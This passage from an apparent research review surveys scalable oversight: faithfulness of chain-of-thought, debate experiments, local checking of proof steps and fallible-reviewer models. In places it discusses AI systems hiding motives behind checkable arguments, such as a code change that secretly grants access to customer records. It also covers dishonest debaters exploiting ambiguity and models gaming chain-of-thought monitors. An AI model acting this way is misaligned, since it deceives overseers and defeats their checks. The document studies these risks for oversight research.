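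Du and colleagues then asked language models to rate the importance of steps from the text alone. These judges saw the problem, the correct answer, the full response and the step in question. Consequential steps made up only 1.8% of the steps in the main test, so the researchers scored the judges on how well they ranked those steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels are noisy estimates. The researchers estimated a realistic limit, called the *noise ceiling*, by using half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half, which gave a score of about 0.6. The best judge without special training scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On a separate set of contest problems, it reached about a sixth of the ceiling.

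Training the judges on measured importance helped much more with responses that ended in a wrong answer. The trained judges scored between 0.28 and 0.30 on these, roughly half the ceiling, compared with at most 0.10 on responses that ended in a correct answer. Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which makes it easy to identify. All the responses came from small models solving mathematics problems, and Du and colleagues did not test human judges.

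In another experiment, which bears more directly on faithfulness, they gave a small reasoning model 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers had clearly said yes. Without a hint, the model sided with the poster in 37% of cases. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, it did so in 95%. The model wrote nearly as many steps with the hint as without it, but the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, so in most responses with the hint, the reasoning made no measurable difference to the answer. In earlier tests, a response counted as faithful if it followed a hint and mentioned it, but even a step that mentions the hint may have no effect on the answer.

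A step can be unimportant in this sense and still be essential to the argument. Suppose a model is already certain to answer that 8053 is prime. None of the 24 divisions will change its answer, so each has an advantage of zero. But if the model leaves out the division by 89, the proof has a gap. Du and colleagues make the same point about a model that evaluates a logical expression and would get the right answer no matter where it restarted. An overseer who checked only the steps that affect the answer could therefore miss a false step that the proof depends on.

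### When an overseer needs both

An argument can be checkable but unfaithful, because a judge checks whether the premises are true and support the conclusion, regardless of how anyone arrived at them. If a model remembers the factors 83 and 97 from its training data but claims to have found them by trial division, its account is false but the factorisation is still correct. Kim and Lee's translator relies on this, since it writes a justification for an answer that another model found.

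An overseer who only wants to know whether a claim is true does not need faithfulness when a check settles the claim, as it does here. Selective evidence is harder to deal with. Wen and colleagues found that models sometimes supported wrong answers with fragments picked from the passage, so a judge could confirm every quotation and still be misled by what the model left out. It would help to know whether the model weighed the whole passage or chose its answer first and then looked for quotations to fit.

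An overseer may also want to know what a system is trying to do. Suppose a model proposes a change to a company's software and gives a checkable argument that the software will run faster. The argument may be flawless even if the model chose that change because it would also give the model access to customer records. The argument can establish the gain in speed, but the company needs a faithful account of the model's reasoning to learn about the other motive. A faithful account also helps predict behaviour. Someone who knows that the user's opinion decided the answer about tipping can expect a different answer for a user with the opposite opinion.

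Emmons and colleagues seek some of this assurance without measuring faithfulness. They argue that a model cannot succeed at a sufficiently hard task without writing out its reasoning, so a harmful plan that requires such reasoning should leave traces in the text. The results of Du and colleagues give this some support. Almost every response to the hardest contest problems had at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems more often had none.

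But this protection may weaken as models improve. Du and colleagues also measured the share of responses that were more likely than not to end correctly at every point from the first step onwards. That share rose from 25% to 39% between their smallest and largest models, and from 24% to 61% when they switched on the smallest model's extended reasoning mode. A better model may effectively solve a problem before it starts to write, even if a weaker model can solve the same problem only by reasoning in writing.

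An overseer who needs both legibility and faithfulness may do better with two texts, a division of labour that Kirchner and colleagues suggested. A judge would check a separate argument, while a monitor would read the chain of thought for signs that the model had some other reason for making the argument. Developers would train only the argument to satisfy the judge. Emmons and colleagues advise against training a model on the scores they propose for its chain of thought, since it could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

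## Local checkability of each step

An argument is *locally checkable* if the judge can assess each step correctly from that step's premises and conclusion alone. Several people could then share the work of judging a long argument, each reading only one step.

### Why valid steps add up

A step is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. If every leaf of an argument tree is true and every step is valid on its stated premises, then the main claim is true. The proof is by induction on height. Give each leaf a height of 0, and give every other claim a height one greater than that of its highest premise. The leaves are true by assumption. Now take a claim of height *h* > 0 and suppose that every lower claim is true. Its premises are all lower, so they are true, and because the step is valid, the claim is true as well. Every claim in the tree is therefore true, including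 the main claim.

The same reasoning gives a way to find the error when the main claim is false. The search starts at that claim. If all its premises are true, the step from them is invalid. If one of them is false, the search moves down to that premise and repeats the check. The tree is finite, so the search must end at an invalid step or a false leaf. Debate relies on this, because an honest debater who knows which claims are false can lead the judge to one small error. However, an invalid step can have a true conclusion, so a failed check is a reason to reject the argument but doesn't show that the claim is false.

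A proof that 8053 is prime can list the remainder when 8053 is divided by each prime up to its square root. One line might read "83 × 97 = 8051, and 8053 − 8051 = 2, so dividing 8053 by 83 leaves a remainder of 2." To check this line, the judge does one multiplication and one subtraction, and doesn't need to see the other 23 divisions or even know what a prime number is. If a dishonest prover claims the same remainder for 8051, the subtraction gives 0 and the judge rejects the line. To catch a prover who leaves out 83, the judge must also check the claim that the list omits no prime in that range.

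The induction works only if four conditions hold. The judge must have some other reason to accept the leaves, since checking steps does not establish them. No claim may support itself through a circle of other claims. Each step must be valid, not just plausible. Each claim must mean the same thing where one step proves it and where the next step uses it. Arithmetic usually meets these conditions, but arguments in ordinary prose often fail the last two.

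### Context that overturns a quotation

Further information cannot undo a valid step. Once the judge has worked out the remainder of 8053 on division by 83, nothing elsewhere in the argument can change it. Evidence is different. When Ought asked people to judge claims about film reviews from short quotations, many of the false claims had a quotation that supported them only out of context. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. The pattern was:

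P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim was more likely than not given the quotation, and very unlikely given the whole review.

For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one of them was a college graduate. These clues were spread over a review that might run to 5,000 characters, so the expert writing the rebuttal could not fit them into a 200-character quotation.

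A judge would be right to say that these quotations make the claim likely. But even when a step like this is correct and its premises are true, its conclusion can be false, so the induction no longer works.

### Words that change meaning between steps

A prover can also break the induction by using one phrase in two senses. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three lie between 0 and 5, two lie between 5 and 10, and 3 + 2 = 5. If "between" includes both ends, the two counts are correct, but both include 5, so their sum is one too high. If each number belongs to only one interval, adding the counts is valid, but one of the counts is wrong. A judge who reads "between" in whichever sense makes each step correct will find no error.

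*Writeup* describes how this problem arose in debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers before a judge who found it confusing. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates missed this target even when capable judges spent about an hour, because dishonest debaters avoided questions and drew attention away from their weak points. The researchers then had debaters divide their arguments into short claims and spend each round on one disputed claim. The judge decided the debate mostly on the last round, which made the judgement more local but also made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater.

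In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that the iceberg displaces more water when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not increase, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but its displacement does not increase. The debater could use whichever meaning helped defend the part under attack. The judge could not simply penalise ambiguity, because an honest debater with 250 characters for an argument was also bound to be ambiguous.

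Barnes and colleagues proposed *cross-examination* to stop debaters from changing what their statements mean. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and show the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. The opponent can ask several times. If the answers agree, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If they differ, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

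This works only under several assumptions:

- The copy must have no information about the later debate. That is possible with an AI model but not with a person. For human debaters, the researchers suggested replaying the debate from an earlier point, which requires good faith, or bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part.
- The honest debater must be able to predict the other's answers. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that the debaters are copies of the same model and know the same things.
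- The dishonest debater must eventually say something specific. The researchers expect that a debater who refuses to commit to a claim will be unable to use it, but they accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still succeed.
- The judge must recognise a contradiction and treat it as decisive. The rules therefore tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest.

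The researchers say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they offer this as an impression rather than a measured success rate.

### True claims that mislead together

Dishonest debaters also broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true. An honest opponent had to pick a claim to dispute, but none of them was false. The error was in the step from those claims to the answer, and the rules gave debaters no way to dispute that step.

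Barnes and Christiano's later *Debate update* adds a question to every round about which answer is better, given the claims made so far. The honest debater can then make the implication from those claims to the answer the subject of the next round. This helps only if the debater can explain what is wrong with the implication and the judge can follow the explanation.

Probabilities cause a related difficulty. A dishonest debater may rely on two claims, A and B, that cannot both be true. An honest debater may know this without knowing which one is false, and so give each a probability of 50%. A judge who sees the claims separately has no reason to object to either. Barnes and Christiano have debaters assess B on the assumption that A is true, so A gets 50% and B gets 0%. This exposes the conflict, but the question about B must now include A as a premise. None of these repairs deals with long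 arguments in which almost every step passes and neither debater can find the flaw.

### Judges who saw one step each

Ought's 2020 experiment tested local checking directly. Ought focused on the 49 of its 51 film-review trees in which every step had at least four judgements. An expert who had read the whole review, and was at least 90% sure, judged the main claim true in 24 of these trees and false in 25.

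Each tree had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added a layer of subclaims, and each judge saw only one step. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. The 49 trees had 207 steps at this depth, and Ought collected 1,552 judgements of them.

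Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed, a "weakest-link" rule that follows the logic of the induction. To decide whether a step passed, it ranked the probabilities that different judges had given, took the value at a chosen percentile and compared it with a threshold. It chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the results. The aim was to accept as many true claims as possible while more than 80% of the accepted claims were true. The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees:

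| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Even the best figure is a modest gain over the 0.51 accuracy of rejecting every claim, and more than half of the true claims still failed. The figure for depth 2 also depends on unusual settings. Ought used a threshold of 23% and the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest probability that any judge gave. Accuracy was 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%. According to Ought, the results do not show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly. Nobody judged a whole depth-2 tree, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy the judges lost by seeing only one step.

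Some evidence suggested that judges could find the bad steps. Nine trees with false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile judgement was below 25%, compared with one tree with a true claim. But judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false.

With the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, nine false claims passed, and Ought looked for the causes. Judges failed to notice that part of a claim had no evidence in eight of the nine trees, and a step was too complex for them, also in eight. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer had emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Nothing connected the two, and the reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic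 treatment of history. The expert writing the rebuttal could only quote the review, so they could not point out the missing link. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words, which would let the expert dispute that the subclaims imply the claim, much as Barnes and Christiano's extra question does.

Twelve true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the failures. In six trees, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree. For example, one review praised a film by describing the indignities its heroine suffers, such as having a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, so dividing it into quotations loses the evidence.

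### Premises that people leave out

Even in pure logic, people's written steps are often not locally checkable. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examined P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with human-written derivations. Each step cites the premises or earlier steps it uses. A language model translated each step's conclusion into first-order logic, and a program then tested whether the conclusion followed from the cited statements alone.

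Of the 1,305 steps that the program tested, 230 failed. When the program could use all the problem's original premises, 191 of those 230 passed. In one problem, a premise said that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and another said that he had belonged to the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer concluded that some German politician had belonged to both, but cited only the premise about membership. Someone who has read the whole problem can easily fill this gap. A strictly local judge, who checks each step only against the premises it cites, rejects the correct argument, which reduces completeness.

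Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 failures by hand. They attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation and 7 to the dataset's own formal version of the problem. In one of the human errors, a premise said that a song did not have every property in a set, and the writer concluded that it lacked a particular one.

Overall, 202 of the 386 derivations (52.3%) passed every check. This is a poor estimate of how well people reason, since most of the failed steps were justified but lacked a citation. Other steps were never tested because they referred to a missing step or could not be expressed in the problem's formal vocabulary.

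### Making steps self-contained

One way to supply the missing premises is to rewrite the argument before judging it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) does this for mathematical proofs. A language model divides the proof into modules, each containing a set of premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in ordinary mathematical prose. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the dependencies are not circular. It may also inherit definitions and assumptions from the larger result it belongs to.

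The model then checks each module separately, using the module's premises, conclusion c and proof π, along with the statements of any other modules that the proof uses. It assumes those other modules are correct and determines whether π proves c, including whether the conditions for using the other results hold. If every module passes, the theorem follows by the induction argument.

The rewriting can expose a step that relies on a stronger claim than the one proved earlier. In a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an earlier result showed that a set S could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The model detected the difference once the two statements were side by side in one module.

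Barkallah and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the judge has to read for each check. Suppose the premises, conclusion and proof of each module have length at most L, and modules inherit assumptions through at most D levels. The text needed for one check is then at most proportional to L(L + D + 1), however many modules the proof has. The theorem does not limit how often the judge is wrong about a module.

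For evidence on that, the researchers compared the method with a model that read the whole original proof and listed its errors. They used three sets of proofs:

- *Competition problems.* On 200 proofs written by AI models, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs. The modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.
- *Research papers.* On 100 papers with 109 errors that the papers' own authors later disclosed, the modular method found more of the errors and raised fewer apparent false alarms. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs.
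- *Research problems.* On 16 attempted proofs with 24 errors identified by mathematicians, one run of the modular method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary method. That is a difference of about three errors.

Further tests on the competition problems suggest that part of the improvement came from stating the premises explicitly, since a model that read the entire rewritten proof at once, without separate checks, still did better than one that read the original. A model that judged the original steps in isolation did much worse than one that judged each step with the full solution in view. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the benchmark counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error. A local judge will often pass such a step, which is correct by the standard of the induction argument.

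The full method combines local checks with a review of the whole solution. After the separate checks, a model called a *calibrator* reviews all the objections alongside the original solution, and it can dismiss an objection or add an error that the checks missed. When the researchers accepted the separate verdicts without this review, the method did worse than a single reading of the original proof. Some judgement of the whole was therefore necessary, at least with this model and these proofs.

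*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code for some of the checking. A language model translates a chain of thought into a list of steps that name their premises. Code then checks that no step depends on a later one and repeats the calculations it can execute. Another call to a language model judges the remaining steps, for example by assessing whether a deduction follows from its premises. In a separate test on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, this checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

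When the checker finds an error, it returns a report and the original model tries again, up to a limit of five rounds. The table shows the effect on one reasoning model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, and the share of checks on calculation steps that code could do:

| Task | Accuracy without VeryTrace | With VeryTrace | Calculation checks done by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 83.3% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
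| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 89.3% | 62.3–71.2% |
| Working out family relationships from stories | 36.0% | 70.0% | 2.8% |

The mathematics test had only 30 problems, so the gain there is two more correct answers. On the family stories, an existing method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft did equally well, at 70.3%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it kept up because there was so little for code to check. All these gains combine the effect of checking with that of extra attempts, so they are weaker evidence about the judge's reliability than the error rates on the separate test.

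Many deductions still depend on a language model's judgment. VeryTrace has a short list of permitted forms of inference, and reasoning that fits none of them goes into a general category with no fixed structure. The last check, which Zhong and colleagues found necessary, is also less local than the others. It tests whether the final answer follows from the established claims, and the model that decides this is given all of those claims, so its input grows with the argument.

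Neither study included a prover trained to get errors past the checks, so the results cover only ordinary mistakes. A dishonest prover could put errors where the checks are weakest.

### Errors that disappear in translation

In all three of the 2026 studies, a language model restates the argument before the judge checks it, and the model may repair a flaw or change a claim. The judge can then assess every step of the translation correctly and still be wrong about the original.

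The researchers took different precautions. Barkallah and colleagues told their model not to repair the proof, then compared each part of the new version with the original. Leaving out the comparison made the results slightly worse. Zhong and colleagues worried that a model that had seen the reasoning might omit any rule the reasoning broke, so they had a model list the rules from the problem statement alone, before the translation. This raised accuracy on the mathematics problems and the easiest planning tasks, but slightly lowered it on the family stories.

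Ansari and Liza checked by hand the translations of 50 randomly chosen steps that had passed their test. Forty-six were faithful, three were stronger than what the person had written, and one changed the meaning. Before they began, they also had to discard 354 of the 763 problems whose formal versions the software could read, because the premises did not support the answer that the dataset gave as correct.

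A local judge cannot detect these errors from the translated step alone. Someone has to compare it with the original, and may need the surrounding text to know what the original meant, as with the quotation about "rich kids". A correct proof can also prove the wrong theorem, so for the research problems Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the theorem matched the problem they had set. They suggest training models to write proofs in modules, which would remove the need for translation. The judge would still have to understand the words in each module as the prover meant them.

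## The size of a step and the number of steps

A judge can have all the premises of a step and still misjudge it because the step is too hard. Checking Frank Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 needs no further context, but few people could multiply a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one in their heads. Ought also found that some false claims passed because a step was too complex for its judges. The obvious remedy is to keep steps small, but that requires a way to measure their size.

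### What counts as a small step

A step's length in symbols is easy to measure, but longer steps aren't always harder to check. The short claim "8053 is prime" takes 24 divisions to check, while the longer line "83 × 97 = 8051, and 8053 − 8051 = 2" takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Extra symbols can even make a step easier. Someone who hesitates over 83 × 97 = 8051 may follow 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051 at once, because 97 is 3 less than 100.

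Another measure of a step's size is how many times it applies an inference rule. In a formal proof, each line follows from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list, so anyone can count the applications. The count depends on the list, though. If the list has a rule for evaluating any product, Cole's multiplication takes one application, as does 2 × 2 = 4. If it has rules only for single digits, Cole's multiplication takes more than a hundred.

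Effort limits a judge. For a given judge and error rate e, the *step size* is the least effort, perhaps in minutes, that the judge needs to keep the probability of misjudging the step at or below e. The judge must reach that rate both when the step is valid and when a dishonest prover has replaced it with an invalid one. If no amount of effort is enough, the step is too large for that judge at that error rate.

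Counts of symbols or rules predict how well a judge will check a step only as far as they track this effort, which varies between judges. Someone with a computer can check Cole's product in seconds, while someone with a pencil may need several minutes and still make a mistake. A definition based on effort therefore has to name a judge. It is also less convenient than a count, because someone has to find out how often the judge errs instead of reading the size of a step off the page.

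### How checking errors accumulate

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a valid step with probability e, and rejects the whole argument if any step fails. If the errors are independent, the judge accepts a valid argument of n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. For the 24 divisions that show 8053 is prime, this is about 0.79 when e is 1% and 0.29 when e is 5%. To accept all 24 divisions 95% of the time, the judge would need an error rate of about 0.2% per step. By Pratt's limit, a proof that a hundred-digit number is prime needs at most about 1,300 lines. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of valid lines would accept a proof of that length about twice in a million attempts.

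If the errors tend to occur together, for example because the judge is tired on some days, the argument survives more often than the formula predicts. Whether or not the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection is at most n × e. The argument with 24 steps therefore survives at least 76% of the time if e is 1%. If e is 5%, the bound is no help, because n × e is more than 100%.

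An argument for a false claim may need only one invalid step. It succeeds if the judge misses that step and accepts the others. Adding more valid steps gives the judge more chances to reject a correct argument, but it doesn't make an invalid step easier to notice. A longer argument is therefore better only if its steps are easier to judge.

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one large step 20% of the time, and the prover splits it into four. If the judge wrongly rejects each smaller step 2% of the time, the chance of a wrongful rejection falls to 8%. If the rate is 6%, it rises to 22%. Splitting the step helps only if the rate for each smaller step is below about 5.4%, roughly a quarter of the original rate. A drop that large seems likely for a multiplication that overloads a person's memory. It is less likely for a step that was already easy, because each new step adds work, such as finding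 its premises and recalling what the symbols mean.

### Hume's doubt and the remedies

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that the rules of mathematics are certain but that people can err in applying them. He considered a long sum, which can be broken into additions of two numbers. Nobody is entirely certain of the total. But if every addition were certain, the total would be too, so Hume concluded that even a single addition is only probable. In the notation above, (1 − e)^n can be less than 1 only if e is greater than 0. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* notes that someone could dispute this conclusion for self-evident judgements. Even if Hume is right, the error rate may be tiny. At one error per million additions, a sum of a thousand additions is still 99.9% reliable.

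Hume then argued that a person who estimates their own reliability may get that estimate wrong, and may also misjudge how likely they are to have got it wrong. He claimed that each new doubt removes some of the original belief, so an endless series of doubts would leave none. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* reports that the philosopher David Stove called this "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

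A quantity can be reduced infinitely many times without approaching zero. Someone who takes 1/4 from 1, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on will never have less than 1/2 left. Also, an uncertain estimate may be either too high or too low. A judge who puts their error rate at 5%, then decides that 3% and 7% are equally likely, should still expect to be wrong 5% of the time.

Hume did not think anyone really loses all belief in this way. He held that an argument convinces people less the harder they must work to follow it. If so, a large step can fail to convince a judge who has found nothing wrong with it.

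He also described how people gain confidence despite their mistakes. A mathematician rechecks a proof, then friends approve it, and finally scholars at large do. Merchants arrange their accounts so they don't have to rely on the accountant's skill alone. Each of these remedies can slow the accumulation of errors.

Suppose the judge rechecks any step that fails and rejects it only if it fails twice. If errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting a valid step falls from 5% to 0.25%, and an argument with 24 valid steps passes 94% of the time instead of 29%. But a judge who misses an invalid step 10% of the time on one check will accept it 19% of the time under this rule.

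A majority vote of three independent judges avoids this problem. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps and misses 10% of invalid ones, the majority wrongly rejects about 0.7% and misses 2.8%. A true argument of 24 steps then survives 84% of the time. The vote takes up to three times the effort, and these figures hold only if the judges err independently. If half of the wrongful rejections come from wording that misleads every judge, adding judges cannot raise the survival rate above about 54%.

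An argument that reaches its result by two routes can help a judge find mistakes, as long as the judge looks again when the routes disagree. For example, an accountant can total a table by rows and then by columns. If the grand totals differ, there is a mistake somewhere, and the accountant can look for it instead of discarding the accounts. But if a judge accepts the claim when either route passes, a dishonest prover has two chances to succeed.

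### A review by a fallible person

Zhang and colleagues build human error into a formal model of checking. A reviewer questions a prover about a fixed claim, one check at a time. If the claim is false and the reviewer carries out a check correctly, the claim passes with probability at most q. The reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every check that the reviewer gets wrong passes, so the probability that a false claim passes a check is at most

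q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and the reviewer rejects the claim after one failed check. The reviewer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For a δ of 5%, the threshold is 20. The reviewer also rejects the claim if a fixed budget of rounds runs out before the value reaches the threshold.

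*Soundness* holds because the evidence value cannot rise on average when the claim is false. In that case, each check multiplies the value by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to 0. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below 0 and cannot rise on average reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The reviewer therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the prover adapts its answers. The proof doesn't assume that the rounds are independent.

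*Completeness* requires a true claim to survive every round. Let a be the lowest probability that an honest prover answers a question adequately. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold within the budget, the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)^K. This has the same form as (1 − e)^n, except that e now includes the prover's failures as well as the reviewer's. The soundness target therefore sets a minimum number of checks and the completeness target sets a maximum, and sometimes no number meets both.

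### Checking a matrix product

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with matrices, which are grids of numbers. The prover claims that A × B = C, and the reviewer could check this by multiplying A by B and comparing the result with C. Freivalds found a faster test in 1977. The reviewer picks a random column t of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times t. Each multiplication involves a matrix and a single column, so the test takes much less work than multiplying two matrices.

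For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but suppose the prover writes 9 instead of 8. If t is (1, 1), then B × t is (2, 3) and A × (B × t) is (8, 18). The prover's matrix gives (8, 19), so the reviewer rejects it. If t is (1, 0), both sides give (4, 10) and the reviewer misses the error. Two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s reveal it.

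In general, the test exposes a wrong product with probability at least 1/2. Suppose the entry of C in row j and column k is wrong. Changing the kth number in t from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row j by the size of that error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each test uses a fresh random column, so q is 1/2 however many tests came before.

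Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with one full multiplication for 20-by-20 matrices, using arithmetic modulo 101. In both cases, the reviewer has 120 units of effort and the same arithmetic tool. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| | One full multiplication | Five random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 15,600 | 11,700 |
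| Effort per check | 120 | 24 |
| Highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check | 0 | 1/2 |
| Upper bound on accepting a false claim | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Lower bound on accepting a true claim | 93.8% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication is exact, but it misses the soundness target because its bound on false acceptance is the chance that the reviewer carries it out wrongly. With five tests, a false claim has to pass every one, so its probabilities of passing each test multiply. Five is the only number of tests that works, because four would leave the bound at 6.5% and six would push the acceptance of true claims below 90%. Doing the full multiplication twice would not help, because the reviewer would complete both correctly only about 88% of the time.

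The five tests succeed under a demanding condition. For the full multiplication to meet both targets, the reviewer would have to carry it out correctly 95% of the time. For the five tests, the required rate is about 98.9% per test, because a true claim has to survive all of them and the prover may also answer inadequately. Dividing the check works only if each part is so much easier that the reviewer can reach this higher rate. To express that, the model sets

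c = f(effort, expertise) × exp(−load / r(expertise))

where *load* is the amount of material the reviewer must read and keep in mind. The factor f rises with effort and expertise, up to a limit, and r rises with expertise. The five tests together must therefore have a sufficiently lower load than the full multiplication to make up for dividing the effort and for the extra chances to fail.

In the example, Zhang and colleagues assume a load of 0.20 for the full multiplication and at most 0.014 for each test. The factor f reaches its ceiling of 0.995 at about 23 units of effort, so a reviewer gains nothing from the other 97 units spent on the full multiplication. By the definition of step size above, the multiplication is too large for this reviewer at a 5% error rate, however long the reviewer works. The ceiling also favours the tests, because f still reaches it for each test when the effort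 is split five ways. The result also depends on the assumed loads. With a load of 0.10, the full multiplication would meet both targets, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%.

Small, easy-to-check steps help much less when only one of them contains the flaw. If a conference schedule fails one of its 100 requirements, a reviewer who checks one at random has a 1% chance of finding the failure, even without making a mistake. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time and δ is 5%, a claim must pass 332 checks, and a true one would almost certainly fail at least one of them through reviewer error. Freivalds' test avoids this difficulty because even one wrong entry affects half of the possible tests.

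The probabilities in the model must hold in every situation the prover can create. A prover might give accurate answers in a form that makes the reviewer more likely to err, so an average error rate from ordinary reviews cannot establish c. Zhang and colleagues had no human participants, so they did not measure how often people do such checks correctly.

Their simulations used a second language model as the reviewer and omitted the prescribed checks and the evidence threshold. With Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as the reviewer, Haiku accepted 67% of correct first answers and 15% of incorrect ones on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of incorrect ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or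 9% when they also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model. These results show that a reviewer's questions can stop being useful when the task gets harder, but do not test the theorems.

### Proofs with steps that the reader can open

A prover who doesn't know which judge will read an argument can write it at several levels of detail. *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) describes a method for doing this, based on twenty years of writing proofs about computer algorithms. Each numbered step has its own proof, which may also consist of numbered steps. On a screen, readers can open the proof of any step they doubt and leave the others closed. Lamport recommends about four to ten steps at each level.

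Lamport's main example is a proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. In four sentences, it shows that a function increases over an interval if its slope is positive throughout. One sentence applies the mean value theorem, by which the slope somewhere between two points equals the average slope between them. That is a single use of a known theorem, but a beginner may not see why it applies. Lamport splits the step into three smaller ones, which a mathematician can skip: the function has a slope at every point between the two, it is therefore continuous there, and so the theorem applies.

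Writing out the steps also revealed a gap in Spivak's proof. Spivak begins by choosing two points in the interval and ends by showing that the function is higher at the second. He never says that this is what "increasing" means, so readers must work out why the proof is finished. Lamport's rules prevent this omission because they require the last step of every proof to establish the statement being proved.

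A hierarchy reduces how much a judge must read to examine one doubtful point. If an argument has ten steps, each of which splits into ten, and each of those into ten more, the bottom level has a thousand steps. A judge can reach any one of them by reading three lists of ten, but a full check still covers all thousand, and errors accumulate as they would without the hierarchy.

Lamport's evidence that structured proofs catch errors comes from personal experience. He found a mistake in a well-known topology textbook only when he rewrote the proof in this form. A mathematician who tried to find the same mistake by writing a structured proof failed at first, and succeeded only when he typed it up for Lamport to read. Referees disagreed about the style. One called Lamport's long proofs tedious, while another thought the style might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable.

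Uri Leron proposed a similar format in 1983 to help students understand proofs. The top level summarises the main ideas, lower levels fill in the details, and short passages between levels explain why the proof proceeds as it does. Many educators recommended the format, some as if research had already shown that it worked. Fuller, Weber and colleagues knew of no study that had tested it, so they ran two, which they reported in *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014).

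In interviews, some students liked the summaries, but many complained that the proofs "jumped around" and made them search for related information in different parts. In a larger study, students who read a structured proof were better at recognising a good summary than those who read an ordinary version. They did somewhat worse on questions about how the proof justified its claims, how its ideas applied elsewhere and how they worked in an example, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

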